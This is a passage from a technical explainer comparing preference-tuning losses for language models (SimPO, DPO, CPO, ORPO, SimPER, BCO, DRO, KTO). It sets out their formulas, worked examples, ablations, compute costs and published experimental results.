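SimPO: β × s × ( gradient of log π(preferred) / its length − gradient of log π(other) / its length )

Here w is the DPO weight from earlier, and s is σ(other's SimPO reward − preferred answer's SimPO reward + γ). For the blue-sky pair, with β at 0.1 for DPO and 2 for SimPO, the numbers are:

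| | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the pair | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Push on each token of the 50-token answer | +0.039 | +0.031 |
| Push on each token of the 20-token answer | −0.039 | −0.077 |
| Sum over the 50-token answer | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Sum over the 20-token answer | −0.8 | −1.5 |

DPO gives every token equal weight, so the longer answer has more influence on the update. Meng and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that DPO can exploit a length bias in its data. SimPO gives the two answers equal influence whatever their lengths, so each token of a shorter answer gets more weight.

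The weights also differ at the start of training. DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, whereas SimPO's weight depends on how the starting model scores the two responses. The blue-sky pair therefore starts with a SimPO weight of 0.79, while a pair whose gap is already far above the target has little effect on training.

### Removing each part, and adding it to DPO

Meng and colleagues removed each element from SimPO in turn. After readers asked whether the same elements would help DPO, they tried that as well. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

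| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO performs worse than DPO on both models, and the trained models write long, repetitive text. Normalising made the average answer about 20% shorter in three of four comparisons across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and 6% longer in the fourth.

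The researchers also measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and answer length on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which is close to the level before preference training. DPO falls in between because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes part of the effect of length.

Without normalisation, SimPO also learned poorly from pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. This is probably because a shorter answer usually has a higher total log-probability from the start, so the loss is already low and training on these pairs changes the model little.

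The evidence for the margin is weaker. Setting γ to zero lowered the score by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where the reported standard deviation of the raw win rate is about 1.4 points. The small drop makes sense, since the tuned γ for that model was only 0.3.

Adding length normalisation to DPO raised its score on Mistral-Base to 21.0%, nearly level with SimPO, so most of SimPO's advantage on that measure doesn't depend on removing the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered DPO's score by about five points. Meng and colleagues point out that the preferred answers tend to be longer in the Mistral-Base data, whereas the paired answers in the Mistral-Instruct data have similar lengths. That explains why normalisation wouldn't help on Mistral-Instruct, but it doesn't explain why the score fell.

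The target margin didn't help DPO on either model. DPO already has a margin of its own, as Meng and colleagues show by rearranging its loss:

DPO loss = −log σ( β × (log π(preferred) − log π(other)) − γ_ref )

where γ_ref = β × (log π_ref(preferred) − log π_ref(other))

For the blue-sky pair, γ_ref is 0.1 × (−65 + 22.5), or −4.25. The policy's own term is 0.1 × (−60 + 22), or −3.8, and the difference is 0.45, as before. DPO therefore sets a separate target for each pair, while SimPO uses the same target for every pair. DPO's target is lenient here because the reference model gave the preferred answer a much lower log-probability than the rejected one.

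### Time and memory

On eight H100 GPUs with Llama-3-8B, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU. DPO runs both answers through the policy and the reference model, which makes four forward passes per pair, while SimPO needs only the two through the policy. Both methods also run a backward pass through the policy, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. SimPO therefore does about 25% less computation overall, close to the measured 20% reduction in time.

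The memory saving is small because the frozen reference model needs room only for its weights, whereas the policy also needs room for gradients and optimiser state. The saving disappears if the trainer computes DPO's reference log-probabilities beforehand. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but say it isn't standard practice. Their figure for the saving is 10%, but Lambert estimates that precomputing cuts peak memory by about half, so the saving probably depends a lot on the set-up.

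Precomputing has less effect on run time. The reference model still has to process every answer once, so a single pass over the data takes about as long as before. Precomputing saves time when a team trains on the same pairs repeatedly, for example to compare settings, because the team can reuse the stored values.

### One model fewer, one setting more

SimPO's loss has two settings to tune, β and γ, while DPO's has only β. Meng and colleagues list the manual tuning of γ among their method's limitations. They searched three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. With the four learning rates they considered for every method, trying every combination would take 12 training runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

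They generally recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Of the five settings in the earlier table, only the first two for Llama-3 fall within both ranges, so a team with a new model or dataset should expect to search more widely.

Three related losses also need no reference model, and two of them have fewer settings than SimPO. CPO comes from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), ORPO from Hong, Lee and Thorne's *ORPO* (2024), and SimPER from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues' *SimPER* (2025).

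| Loss | Settings in the formula | Reference model | Length normalisation | Built-in SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | Yes | No | No |
| SimPO | β, γ | No | Yes | No |
| CPO | β, λ | No | No | Yes |
| ORPO | λ | No | Yes | Yes |
| SimPER | None | No | Yes | No |

### CPO: a contrast plus imitation

The inventors of CPO designed it for machine translation. They start from DPO and assume a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. The two reference terms then cancel, leaving only the policy's log-probabilities. To keep the policy close to the preferred translations, they add an ordinary SFT term:

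CPO loss = −log σ( β × (log π(preferred) − log π(other)) ) − λ × log π(preferred)

Some versions of the CPO formula leave out λ, which is the same as setting it to 1. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* omits it, and Meng and colleagues kept λ at 1 when they tuned CPO, so in practice CPO may have only one setting to tune.

With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the blue-sky pair has a contrastive loss of 3.8 and an SFT loss of 60. In the formula as written, the SFT term pushes up the preferred answer's probability about ten times as strongly as the contrastive term does. CPO is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty on bad answers.

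The contrastive part of CPO is SimPO without length normalisation or a margin, and it has the same problem with length. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct with CPO, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 48% longer than SimPO's. This should matter less in translation, where two versions of the same sentence usually have similar lengths. Translation researchers still use CPO. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), for example, builds its training objective on it.

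### ORPO: one stage and one weight

Hong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a dialogue dataset, and found that the log-probability of the rejected answers rose too. The model had learned the general style of the data but not which answers to avoid. To address this, their method, ORPO, adds a penalty for the rejected answer during SFT, so it needs neither a separate preference stage nor a reference model.

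The penalty uses odds. Let P be e raised to the answer's average log-probability, which is the typical probability of one of its tokens. The odds are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

ORPO loss = −log P(preferred) − λ × log σ( log odds(preferred) − log odds(other) )

For the blue-sky pair, P is 0.301 for the preferred answer and 0.333 for the other, so the odds are 0.43 and 0.50. The SFT term is 1.2 and the preference term 0.77. With λ = 0.1, the total is about 1.28, nearly all of it from SFT. The gradient raises the preferred answer's average log-probability about 13 times as strongly as it lowers the other's.

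*RainbowPO* (2024), which puts many of these losses in a common framework, describes ORPO as similar to CPO, except that ORPO normalises for length and compares odds instead of probabilities. Hong and colleagues chose odds because the log odds of two answers differ by more than their log-probabilities do, so the loss can fall without pushing the rejected answer's probability down as far. When they used a plain probability ratio instead, the log-probabilities of rejected answers quickly dropped below −4. With odds, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The choice makes little difference when an answer's probability P is small, because the odds, P/(1 − P), are then nearly equal to P.

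ORPO has a special hyperparameter, λ, although the ORPO paper says it has none. The paper uses a λ of 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. In tests on Mistral, a λ of 0.1 raised the log-probabilities of preferred answers without lowering those of rejected answers. A λ of 0.5 raised the former and lowered the latter, and a λ of 1.0 lowered both. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that GPT-4 grades, the model trained with a λ of 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 on maths, reasoning and extracting information, but better on open-ended categories such as role-play.

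ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO, but that doesn't halve the whole training run. Hong and colleagues allowed up to ten passes over the data for ORPO, compared with one for SFT and then up to three for DPO. Merging SFT and preference training into one stage may also reduce quality somewhat. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO worked better when they started from a model that had already been through SFT, which brings back the separate SFT stage.

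The built-in SFT term also involves a trade-off. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

### SimPER: no settings in the loss

Xiao and colleagues remove β and γ as well. Their loss is the difference between the two typical token probabilities:

SimPER loss = −P(preferred) + P(other)

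P, the same quantity as in ORPO, is one divided by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For the blue-sky pair, the loss is −0.301 + 0.333, or about 0.03. The loss always lies between −1 and 1.

Because SimPER's loss uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, its push on each answer is proportional to that answer's P. Suppose both answers have become much less likely, with average log-probabilities of −3.0 for the preferred answer and −3.1 for the other. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's weight on the pair is still 0.69, so it keeps pushing the worse answer down, while SimPER's pushes have shrunk to about 0.05. Xiao and colleagues argue that this stops the rejected answers from dominating training and lowering the probability of the preferred ones, which often contain the same tokens. In their runs on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the preferred answers lost less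 probability under SimPER than under SimPO at any of the settings they tried.

SimPER also gives only a weak push to good answers that are very unlikely under the model, a drawback their argument leaves out. It may therefore be slow to teach a model anything far from what it already writes. KTO has a similar weakness with good answers far below its reference point.

SimPER's loss has no hyperparameters, but a trainer must still choose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects the results and that the best value differs between methods.

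Xiao and colleagues plot SimPO's MT-Bench scores to show that it needs careful tuning. The scores change with γ, and the best value differs between models. But they also say that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, so some of that variation may be noise. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are more informative. On that benchmark, SimPER beats SimPO on all four models, by 0.9 points on Mistral-Base and by 3.2 to 5.7 on the others. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores for SimPO, DPO and KTO exactly match those of Meng and colleagues, which suggests that they took them from the earlier paper and ran only SimPER. Small differences between the two set-ups could explain a lead of 0.9 points, but probably not one of 5.7.

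## What theory says about replacing pairs with single labels

Unlike SimPO and similar methods, KTO uses single labels instead of pairs, so a rater has to judge each answer against some absolute standard. That standard may differ from prompt to prompt and from rater to rater. In a comparison, the same rater judges both answers to the same prompt, so the standard cancels out.

### Absolute and relative judgement

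Suppose every answer has a hidden quality, and a rater marks it good with probability σ(quality − s), where s is the rater's strictness. In an invented example, nearly all of a small model's answers are good when it is asked for the capital of France, and nearly all are bad when it is asked to prove a hard theorem. For each prompt, answer A's quality is one point higher than answer B's, and s is zero.

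| Prompt | Quality of A and B | Chance of a good label for A | Chance of a good label for B | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 3 and 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Hard proof | −2 and −3 | 12% | 5% | 73% |

Comparisons work equally well on both prompts, whereas the labels mostly reflect which prompt was easier. If a rater labelled A and B independently, the two labels would match 84% of the time on either prompt, and matching labels don't show which answer is better. In the 16% of cases where the labels differed, A would get the good label 73% of the time, the same as in a direct comparison. Two labels on one prompt can therefore replace a comparison only when they differ.

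Differences in strictness between raters cause a similar problem. Suppose A has a quality of 1 and B a quality of 0, and a strict rater (s = 2) labels A while a lenient one (s = −1) labels B. A has a 53% chance of being labeled bad while B is labeled good, and the reverse has only a 7% chance. If either rater compared the two answers, they would prefer A 73% of the time, because s is the same for both answers and cancels.

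Single labels add information about how good each answer is. On the hard proof, two bad labels would lower the probability of both answers and leave more for others, but they don't show which of those others would be better.

Labels made by splitting preference pairs avoid the distortion from easy and hard prompts, because every prompt has one good and one bad answer. This is one reason results on split pairs may not carry over to user clicks.

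Comparing two answers cancels out a rater's strictness, but not differences in taste between raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, reports a result that pairs alone can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, if 60% of comparisons favour A, the pairs don't show whether everyone leans slightly towards A, or 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do.

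### BCO: a classifier whose loss bounds DPO's

Jung and colleagues explain why labels can work at all by tying them to DPO. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), trains the policy as a classifier that tells good answers from bad ones. The classifier's score for an answer is its implicit reward r, which is β times its log-ratio, minus a shift δ that is the same for every answer:

loss for a good answer = −log σ(r − δ)

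loss for a bad answer = −log σ(δ − r)

Take a pair in which the preferred answer has implicit reward a and the other has implicit reward b. The claim is that, for any δ,

−log σ(a − b) ≤ −log σ(a − δ) − log σ(δ − b).

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the sum of the two BCO losses. To prove it, write −log σ(u) as log(1 + e^(−u)). The right side is then the logarithm of a product, which multiplies out to

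1 + e^(−(a − b)) + e^(−(a − δ)) + e^(−(δ − b)).

The first two terms are the ones inside the logarithm in the DPO loss. The last two are always positive, so the BCO total is always larger. Raising δ increases the third term and decreases the fourth, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (a + b)/2.

For the blue-sky pair, a is 0.5 and b is 0.05, and the DPO loss is 0.49. The BCO total is 1.19 when δ is 0, 1.17 when δ is at its best value of 0.275, and 2.63 when δ is 3.

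Each term on the right contains only one answer, so a trainer can calculate it without having the other. Pushing the total down also pushes down a ceiling on the DPO loss. How much this guarantees depends on how close the ceiling is:

| Gap a − b | DPO loss | BCO total, best δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.013 |

Jung and colleagues point out that the bound gets tighter as training succeeds. The difference between the two losses shrinks from 0.69 to 0.01 in the table, but their ratio grows from 2 to about 300. The bound is also reassuring only if the total can get close to zero, which requires labels that don't contradict each other.

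Without pairs, δ can't be each pair's midpoint, so Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the average implicit reward of good answers and that of bad answers, smoothed with a moving average during training. The same δ applies to all prompts. Suppose another pair has implicit rewards of 2.5 and 2.05. Its gap is also 0.45, so its DPO loss is the same 0.49. But if δ stays at 0.275, its BCO total is 2.03, and BCO pushes the bad answer almost nine times as strongly as the good one, while DPO would push both equally.

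### Good and bad labels from different prompts

The bound also requires the good and bad answers to come from the same mix of prompts, because it averages over pairs. Jung and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Its thumbs-up clicks come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down clicks mostly from coding prompts, so a classifier could do well just by distinguishing code from prose.

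BCO corrects for this by weighting each bad answer by

p⁺(x) / p⁻(x),

where p⁺(x) is how common the prompt is among the good labels and p⁻(x) how common it is among the bad ones. With invented counts for the two kinds of prompt, the correction works like this:

| Prompts | Good labels | Bad labels | Weight on each bad label | Weighted total of bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
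| Coding | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

After weighting, the bad labels have the same mix of prompts as the good ones, and lowering the probability of all code no longer reduces the loss.

Nobody knows p⁺ and p⁻ for individual prompts, so Jung and colleagues estimate their ratio with a second, much smaller classifier. A frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and logistic regression uses these to predict the probability that the prompt came with a good label rather than a bad one. If that probability is 80%, the prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The researchers average several regressions to make the estimate steadier.

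This shortcut assumes equal numbers of good and bad labels. With 1,000 good and 10,000 bad ones, the predicted odds would be ten times too low. But if the trainer adds up the losses over all examples, this error makes the weights on the 10,000 bad answers sum to about 1,000. The two labels then have equal influence without KTO's λ weights.

A more serious assumption is that the two sets of labels differ only in their prompts. If users who click thumbs-down are stricter than those who click thumbs-up, a weight based on the prompt can't correct for the difference.

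The correction also weights the bad labels to match the prompts where the model already does well. In the example, this cuts coding's share of the labels from half to a fifth, although coding is where the model needs to improve. A prompt like the hard proof, which gets only bad labels, would have a weight close to zero. BCO therefore discards the information that single labels provide but comparisons don't. Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse, weighting the good labels to match the prompts of the bad ones, which would keep more of the weight on coding.

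### DRO: a learned value for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues avoid a shared baseline altogether. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), starts from the same formula for the best policy as DPO, which implies that

reward − V(x) = β × log-ratio,

where V(x) is β log Z(x), the term that cancels in a pair. DRO trains a second network to predict V from the prompt and penalises any mismatch:

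DRO loss = ½ × ( reward − V(x) − β × log-ratio )²

The reward in DRO can be any number, such as a score of 4 out of 5, or 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

V(x) determines how much a label should change the policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and some share of the reference model's answers to a prompt are good. The ideal V and log-ratios are:

| Share of good answers | Ideal V | Log-ratio for good answers | Log-ratio for bad answers |
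|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | – |
| 50% | 0.93 | +0.7 | −9.3 |
| 10% | 0.77 | +2.3 | −7.7 |
| 1% | 0.54 | +4.6 | −5.4 |
| None | 0 | – | 0 |

If half the answers are good, the best policy can at most double their probability, which is a log-ratio of 0.7. If 1% are good, it can make them about 100 times as likely. When all the answers are good, as with the capital of France, or all are bad, as with the hard proof, the label shouldn't change the policy, because no answer is better than any other. Good-or-bad rewards can't capture the one-point difference between A and B.

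Richemond and colleagues prove that the DRO loss has a single best solution, consisting of the ideal policy and the ideal V, if the data cover every answer the reference model might write. Probabilities must add up to one, so only one V allows zero loss on every answer. The trainer can therefore update the two networks side by side without enforcing the link between them.

Data with one answer per prompt provide far less coverage than this. If the value network memorised its training data, predicting 1 for each prompt with a good answer and 0 for each prompt with a bad one, the loss would be zero even with the policy identical to the reference model. DRO therefore relies on the value network to generalise across similar prompts. Richemond and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, where several answers can share a prompt, so this failure was less likely than it would be with data from user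 clicks.

They also work out how much harm a wrong V can do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a baseline only reduces noise, because the policy generates the answers it learns from and the baseline's effect averages out. With a fixed dataset, the effect doesn't average out, so a wrong baseline biases the policy. Their bound on the error is proportional to the mistake in V divided by β. If β is 0.1 and no answer is more than twice as common under the trained policy as in the data, a mistake of 0.1 in V could change an answer's log-probability by up to 2 nats.

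With two answers per prompt, DRO does not need a value network, because the pair supplies the baseline that the network would otherwise have to learn. For the blue-sky pair with rewards of 1 and 0, reward minus implicit reward is 0.5 for the longer answer and −0.05 for the one-liner. The V that fits both best is their average, 0.225, which leaves errors of +0.275 and −0.275. Adding a constant to both rewards would change V but not these errors, so the loss depends only on differences between the two answers. Richemond and colleagues show that replacing the difference in reward with a preference mark produces IPO, an existing pairwise loss.

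### Three baselines and badly fitted answers

The three losses for single labels differ in their baselines and in how they treat answers that the policy gets badly wrong:

| | BCO | DRO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers | Output of a value network | Average log-ratio of mismatched prompts and answers |
| Shared by | All prompts | Answers to one prompt | One microbatch |
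| Push on a good answer whose log-ratio is far too low | Near its maximum | Grows with the distance | Near zero |
| Push on a good answer whose log-ratio is already very high | Near zero | Downwards | Near zero |

Richemond and colleagues' criticism that KTO assumes the same Z for every prompt applies to KTO as people run it, but not to its definition. At the ideal policy, an answer's log-ratio is its reward divided by β, minus log Z(x). KTO defines z0 as the KL divergence for that prompt, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers. Subtracting z0 from the answer's log-ratio cancels log Z(x), as comparing two answers to the same prompt does, and leaves the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward, divided by β. In practice, KTO estimates z0 from a microbatch of other prompts, each with its own Z, so the terms don't cancel exactly.

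A wrong baseline also does less damage in KTO than in DRO. In KTO, z0 affects only the size of a step, and with β at 0.1, a 2-nat error near the reference point changes that size by about 1%. In DRO, an error in V can reverse the direction of a step. But KTO always raises the probability of an answer with a good label, even on a prompt where every answer is good and there is nothing to learn.

For mislabelled data, the differences in the third row of the table matter most. Because DRO squares the error, a wrong label that the policy strongly contradicts pulls harder than any other example. As the contradiction grows, BCO's pull approaches an upper limit, as DPO's does, while KTO's fades away. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried BCO's curve, log σ, in a concave version of KTO, which lost most of KTO's improvement on GSM8K. That is a reason to doubt the curve, but BCO uses a different baseline,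 so the result doesn't settle how well BCO works.

### Do preferences determine how satisfied people are?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to help explain why KTO can beat DPO on the same data. They have revised the proofs since publication but say the theoretical claims are unchanged.

The first theorem concerns human value, which Ethayarajh and colleagues model as σ(β × (reward − z0)). If β is 1 and z0 is 2, two answers with rewards of 3 and 2 have values of 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.95 but changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The researchers conclude that a loss can fit people's preferences perfectly without maximising the value people get from the answers.

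The conclusion depends on z0 staying fixed while the rewards change, which the current version of the theorem states as an assumption. If z0 were the average reward of the policy's answers to the prompt, it would also rise by 3, and the values wouldn't change. Human-aware losses define their reference point this way, so the assumption fits poorly with the theory behind them.

Even with z0 fixed, both reward functions have the same best policy, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better answers from KTO. It restates the point that comparisons don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with an AI judge, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of judge.

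### Contradictory preferences

The second theorem has more practical content. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and a share p of raters prefer A while the rest prefer B. Write u for β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B). The average DPO loss is

−p × log σ(u) − (1 − p) × log σ(−u).

The slope of the loss is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(u) = p, or u = log( p / (1 − p) ). With p at 60%, u is 0.405. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a gap of 4.05 nats between the log-ratios, so under DPO's ideal policy A is 57.7 times as likely relative to B as it was under the reference model. If the reference model made B 100 times as likely as A, B would still be 1.7 times as likely as A after training, even though the majority prefers A.

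The point at which this happens depends heavily on p and β:

| Share preferring A | β | The policy still favours B if the reference made B likelier by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.25 times |
| 60% | 0.1 | 57.7 times |
| 75% | 0.1 | 59,049 times |

Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a weakness of DPO in the worst case, but it is also what the KL penalty is for. The trainer chooses β to set how much evidence should override the reference model, and 60% is weak evidence if it means three raters out of five. Staying close to the reference model is useful if it rarely writes A because A is garbled or unsafe, but it is a fault if the reference model is simply poor, and a lower β would reduce that fault. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's implicit reward ranks A above B in either case.

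For whole answers, a ratio of 57.7 is small. In the blue-sky example, the reference model gives the one-liner about 3 × 10^18 times the probability of the 50-token answer. If A and B were single answers like these, DPO's ideal policy would favor the minority's choice almost every time the majority preferred a much longer answer. The theorem makes more sense if A and B stand for two kinds of answer, because a real prompt has a vast number of possible answers, and the many ways of explaining how light scatters are together far more likely than any single wording.

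KTO behaves differently on the same data. After the trainer splits the comparisons, A is labelled good in a share p of cases and bad in the rest. With equal weights, a good label pushes A up as strongly as a bad label pushes it down at any log-ratio, because KTO's factor doesn't depend on the label. The net push on A is upwards and proportional to 2p − 1, with an equivalent push downwards on B. When p is 60%, the net push is a fifth of the push from unanimous labels.

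KTO's net push is always towards A, so there is no balance point between the two answers. The push weakens as the policy moves towards A, but it reaches zero only when the policy never produces B. Majorities of 51% and 99% therefore lead to the same final policy, although the policy initially moves about 50 times more slowly with the 51% majority.

BCO does have a balance point. As A's implicit reward rises, the push from its good labels weakens and the push from its bad labels grows, and they balance when σ(a − δ) equals p. By symmetry, σ(b − δ) equals 1 − p, so the gap a − b is 2 × log( p / (1 − p) ), twice the gap under DPO. With p at 60% and β at 0.1, BCO would multiply A's probability relative to B's by about 3,300. When raters disagree, minimising BCO's upper bound on the DPO loss therefore produces a policy that follows the majority more closely than minimising the DPO loss itself.

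The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. DPO's first updates also favour A, since the slope of its loss at u = 0 is 0.5 − p. The losses differ in where they stop, and a short training run may end before either reaches its limit. Many datasets also record only one judgement per pair, so p is effectively 100% in the loss, log( p / (1 − p) ) is infinite, and DPO has no stopping point either. The theorem matters mainly when the data contain repeated judgements, or prompts similar enough for the policy to treat them as the same.

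Whether KTO's behaviour is desirable depends on why the raters disagree. If A is better and 40% of the comparisons are mistakes, always writing A is correct, but if two groups want different things, KTO ignores the smaller one. Raheja and Pochhi describe a similar outcome, known as preference collapse, in reward maximisation without a KL penalty. The KTO paper acknowledges that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more uniform over time. DPO can also over-represent the majority. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, DPO with β at 0.1 learns to write A 98% of the time, and it would match the 60–40 split only with β at 1.

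Ethayarajh and colleagues advise using DPO when preference data have little noise and little intransitivity, and KTO when they have enough of both. Intransitive preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The theorem can't support the advice about intransitivity, because it covers only two answers and a cycle needs at least three. In an evenly balanced cycle, each answer wins half its comparisons, so KTO's good and bad labels cancel exactly. DPO's loss is at its minimum when all three log-ratios are equal, as they are in the reference model. Neither method would therefore change the policy if training started from that model.

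## What the inventors' own experiments found

The theorems don't show which loss trains the better model, so the inventors of KTO, BCO, DRO and SimPO each ran experiments. Most of these experiments used ordinary preference data, so DPO could be trained on the same answers. KTO beat DPO in tests by KTO's inventors but trailed it in most tests by SimPO's inventors.

### KTO and DPO at seven model sizes

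Ethayarajh and colleagues began with the seven models from their test of human-aware losses. Four were from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and three were from the original Llama family, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained on a mix of three public collections of human preferences: Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with the target answer for supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People wrote many of those targets, so even a 50% win rate was hard to reach.

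When both methods followed SFT, KTO roughly matched DPO at every model size. The results at 7 billion parameters and below show little about how the two methods compare, because DPO barely improved on SFT alone at those sizes.

KTO and DPO differed more clearly when the researchers skipped SFT. KTO alone beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, which no other method in the comparison achieved.

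Length probably explains much of this. Without SFT, DPO made the answers far longer, and the models rambled or made up whole conversations. KTO kept answers at about their original length, which helps with a judge instructed to value conciseness. Some rambling remained even after SFT. When asked for shows similar to *Breaking Bad*, a Llama-30B model trained with SFT and DPO answered and then made up several more questions from the user, while the KTO version named three shows and stopped.

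This advantage of KTO matters mainly to teams that want to skip SFT, and most teams start from a model that has already been through SFT.

### One pass over UltraFeedback

The KTO result that other researchers can most easily check comes from Zephyr-β-SFT, the model on which Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested the parts of KTO's loss. It is a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on a dataset of conversations called UltraChat. These are the scores of the whole methods after the same single pass over UltraFeedback, in percent:

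| Test | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 52.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 6.4 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

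KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is the most striking result in the paper. If the test used 200 problems, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points. In that case the lead is very likely real, but the data are consistent with a true lead of anywhere from about 4 to 23 points.

The table compares KTO with a DPO run that barely changed the model's scores from before preference training. A better-tuned DPO run might have had a larger effect, although both methods used DPO's default learning rate, which should have favoured DPO if anything.

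KTO may also have had more training steps. The researchers used batches of 32 examples throughout. If that means 32 single answers for KTO and 32 pairs for DPO, KTO made twice as many updates in one pass through the data. That can't be the main explanation, though, because KTO still scored 50.0% on GSM8K when trained on only one answer from each pair.

### Human raters and GPT-4

Ethayarajh and colleagues also paid for human judgments, which is rare in this literature. They trained one Mistral-7B model with DPO and another with KTO, both on OpenAssistant, then sampled 256 multi-turn prompts from the test set. Workers at an annotation company chose between each model's reply and the SFT target. The workers skipped questions that needed expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model.

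| Judge | KTO's win rate over the SFT target | DPO's win rate over the SFT target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 5.2 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Human raters preferred KTO in 156 comparisons and DPO in 133, a significant difference at the 5% level. The gap was smaller in GPT-4's judgments and wasn't significant.

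The human and GPT-4 results are best read as two noisy measurements that both favour KTO. The two gaps differ by 5.6 points, about one standard error of that difference, which is too little to conclude that people value something in KTO's answers that GPT-4 misses.

GPT-4 was a rough stand-in for human judges. It agreed with individual human judgments 68.7% of the time for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. Two judges choosing independently with these win rates would have agreed about 57% and 52% of the time.

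No rater saw a KTO answer next to a DPO answer, so the comparison between the methods is indirect. The skipped questions also matter, because a coding answer can easily look good but be wrong.

### BCO and DRO against KTO

Two months after KTO appeared, Jung and colleagues compared it with DPO and their own method, BCO. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, splitting the pairs into separate examples for the single-label methods. They then measured how much each method raised the SFT model's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge.

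On Anthropic-HH, KTO gained about half as much as DPO. A plain classifier loss also fell short of DPO. Adding BCO's shift δ improved the classifier on both models and both datasets, and it then outperformed DPO for StableLM on Anthropic-HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback. The researchers describe BCO as on par with DPO and KTO when the data come from pairs.

Every method used one pass over the training data, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6. That learning rate is twice the usual one for DPO and a fifth of what KTO's inventors now recommend. Using the same settings for every method can favour the method they suit best.

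In the second set of experiments, Jung and colleagues imitated user feedback. They took UltraFeedback answers from one model at a time (two sizes of Llama-2 chat, and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on its helpfulness score. There were no pairs, so the comparison left out DPO. The thumbs-down labels came disproportionately from question-answering tasks and from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. BCO's prompt weights are meant to correct this kind of mismatch.

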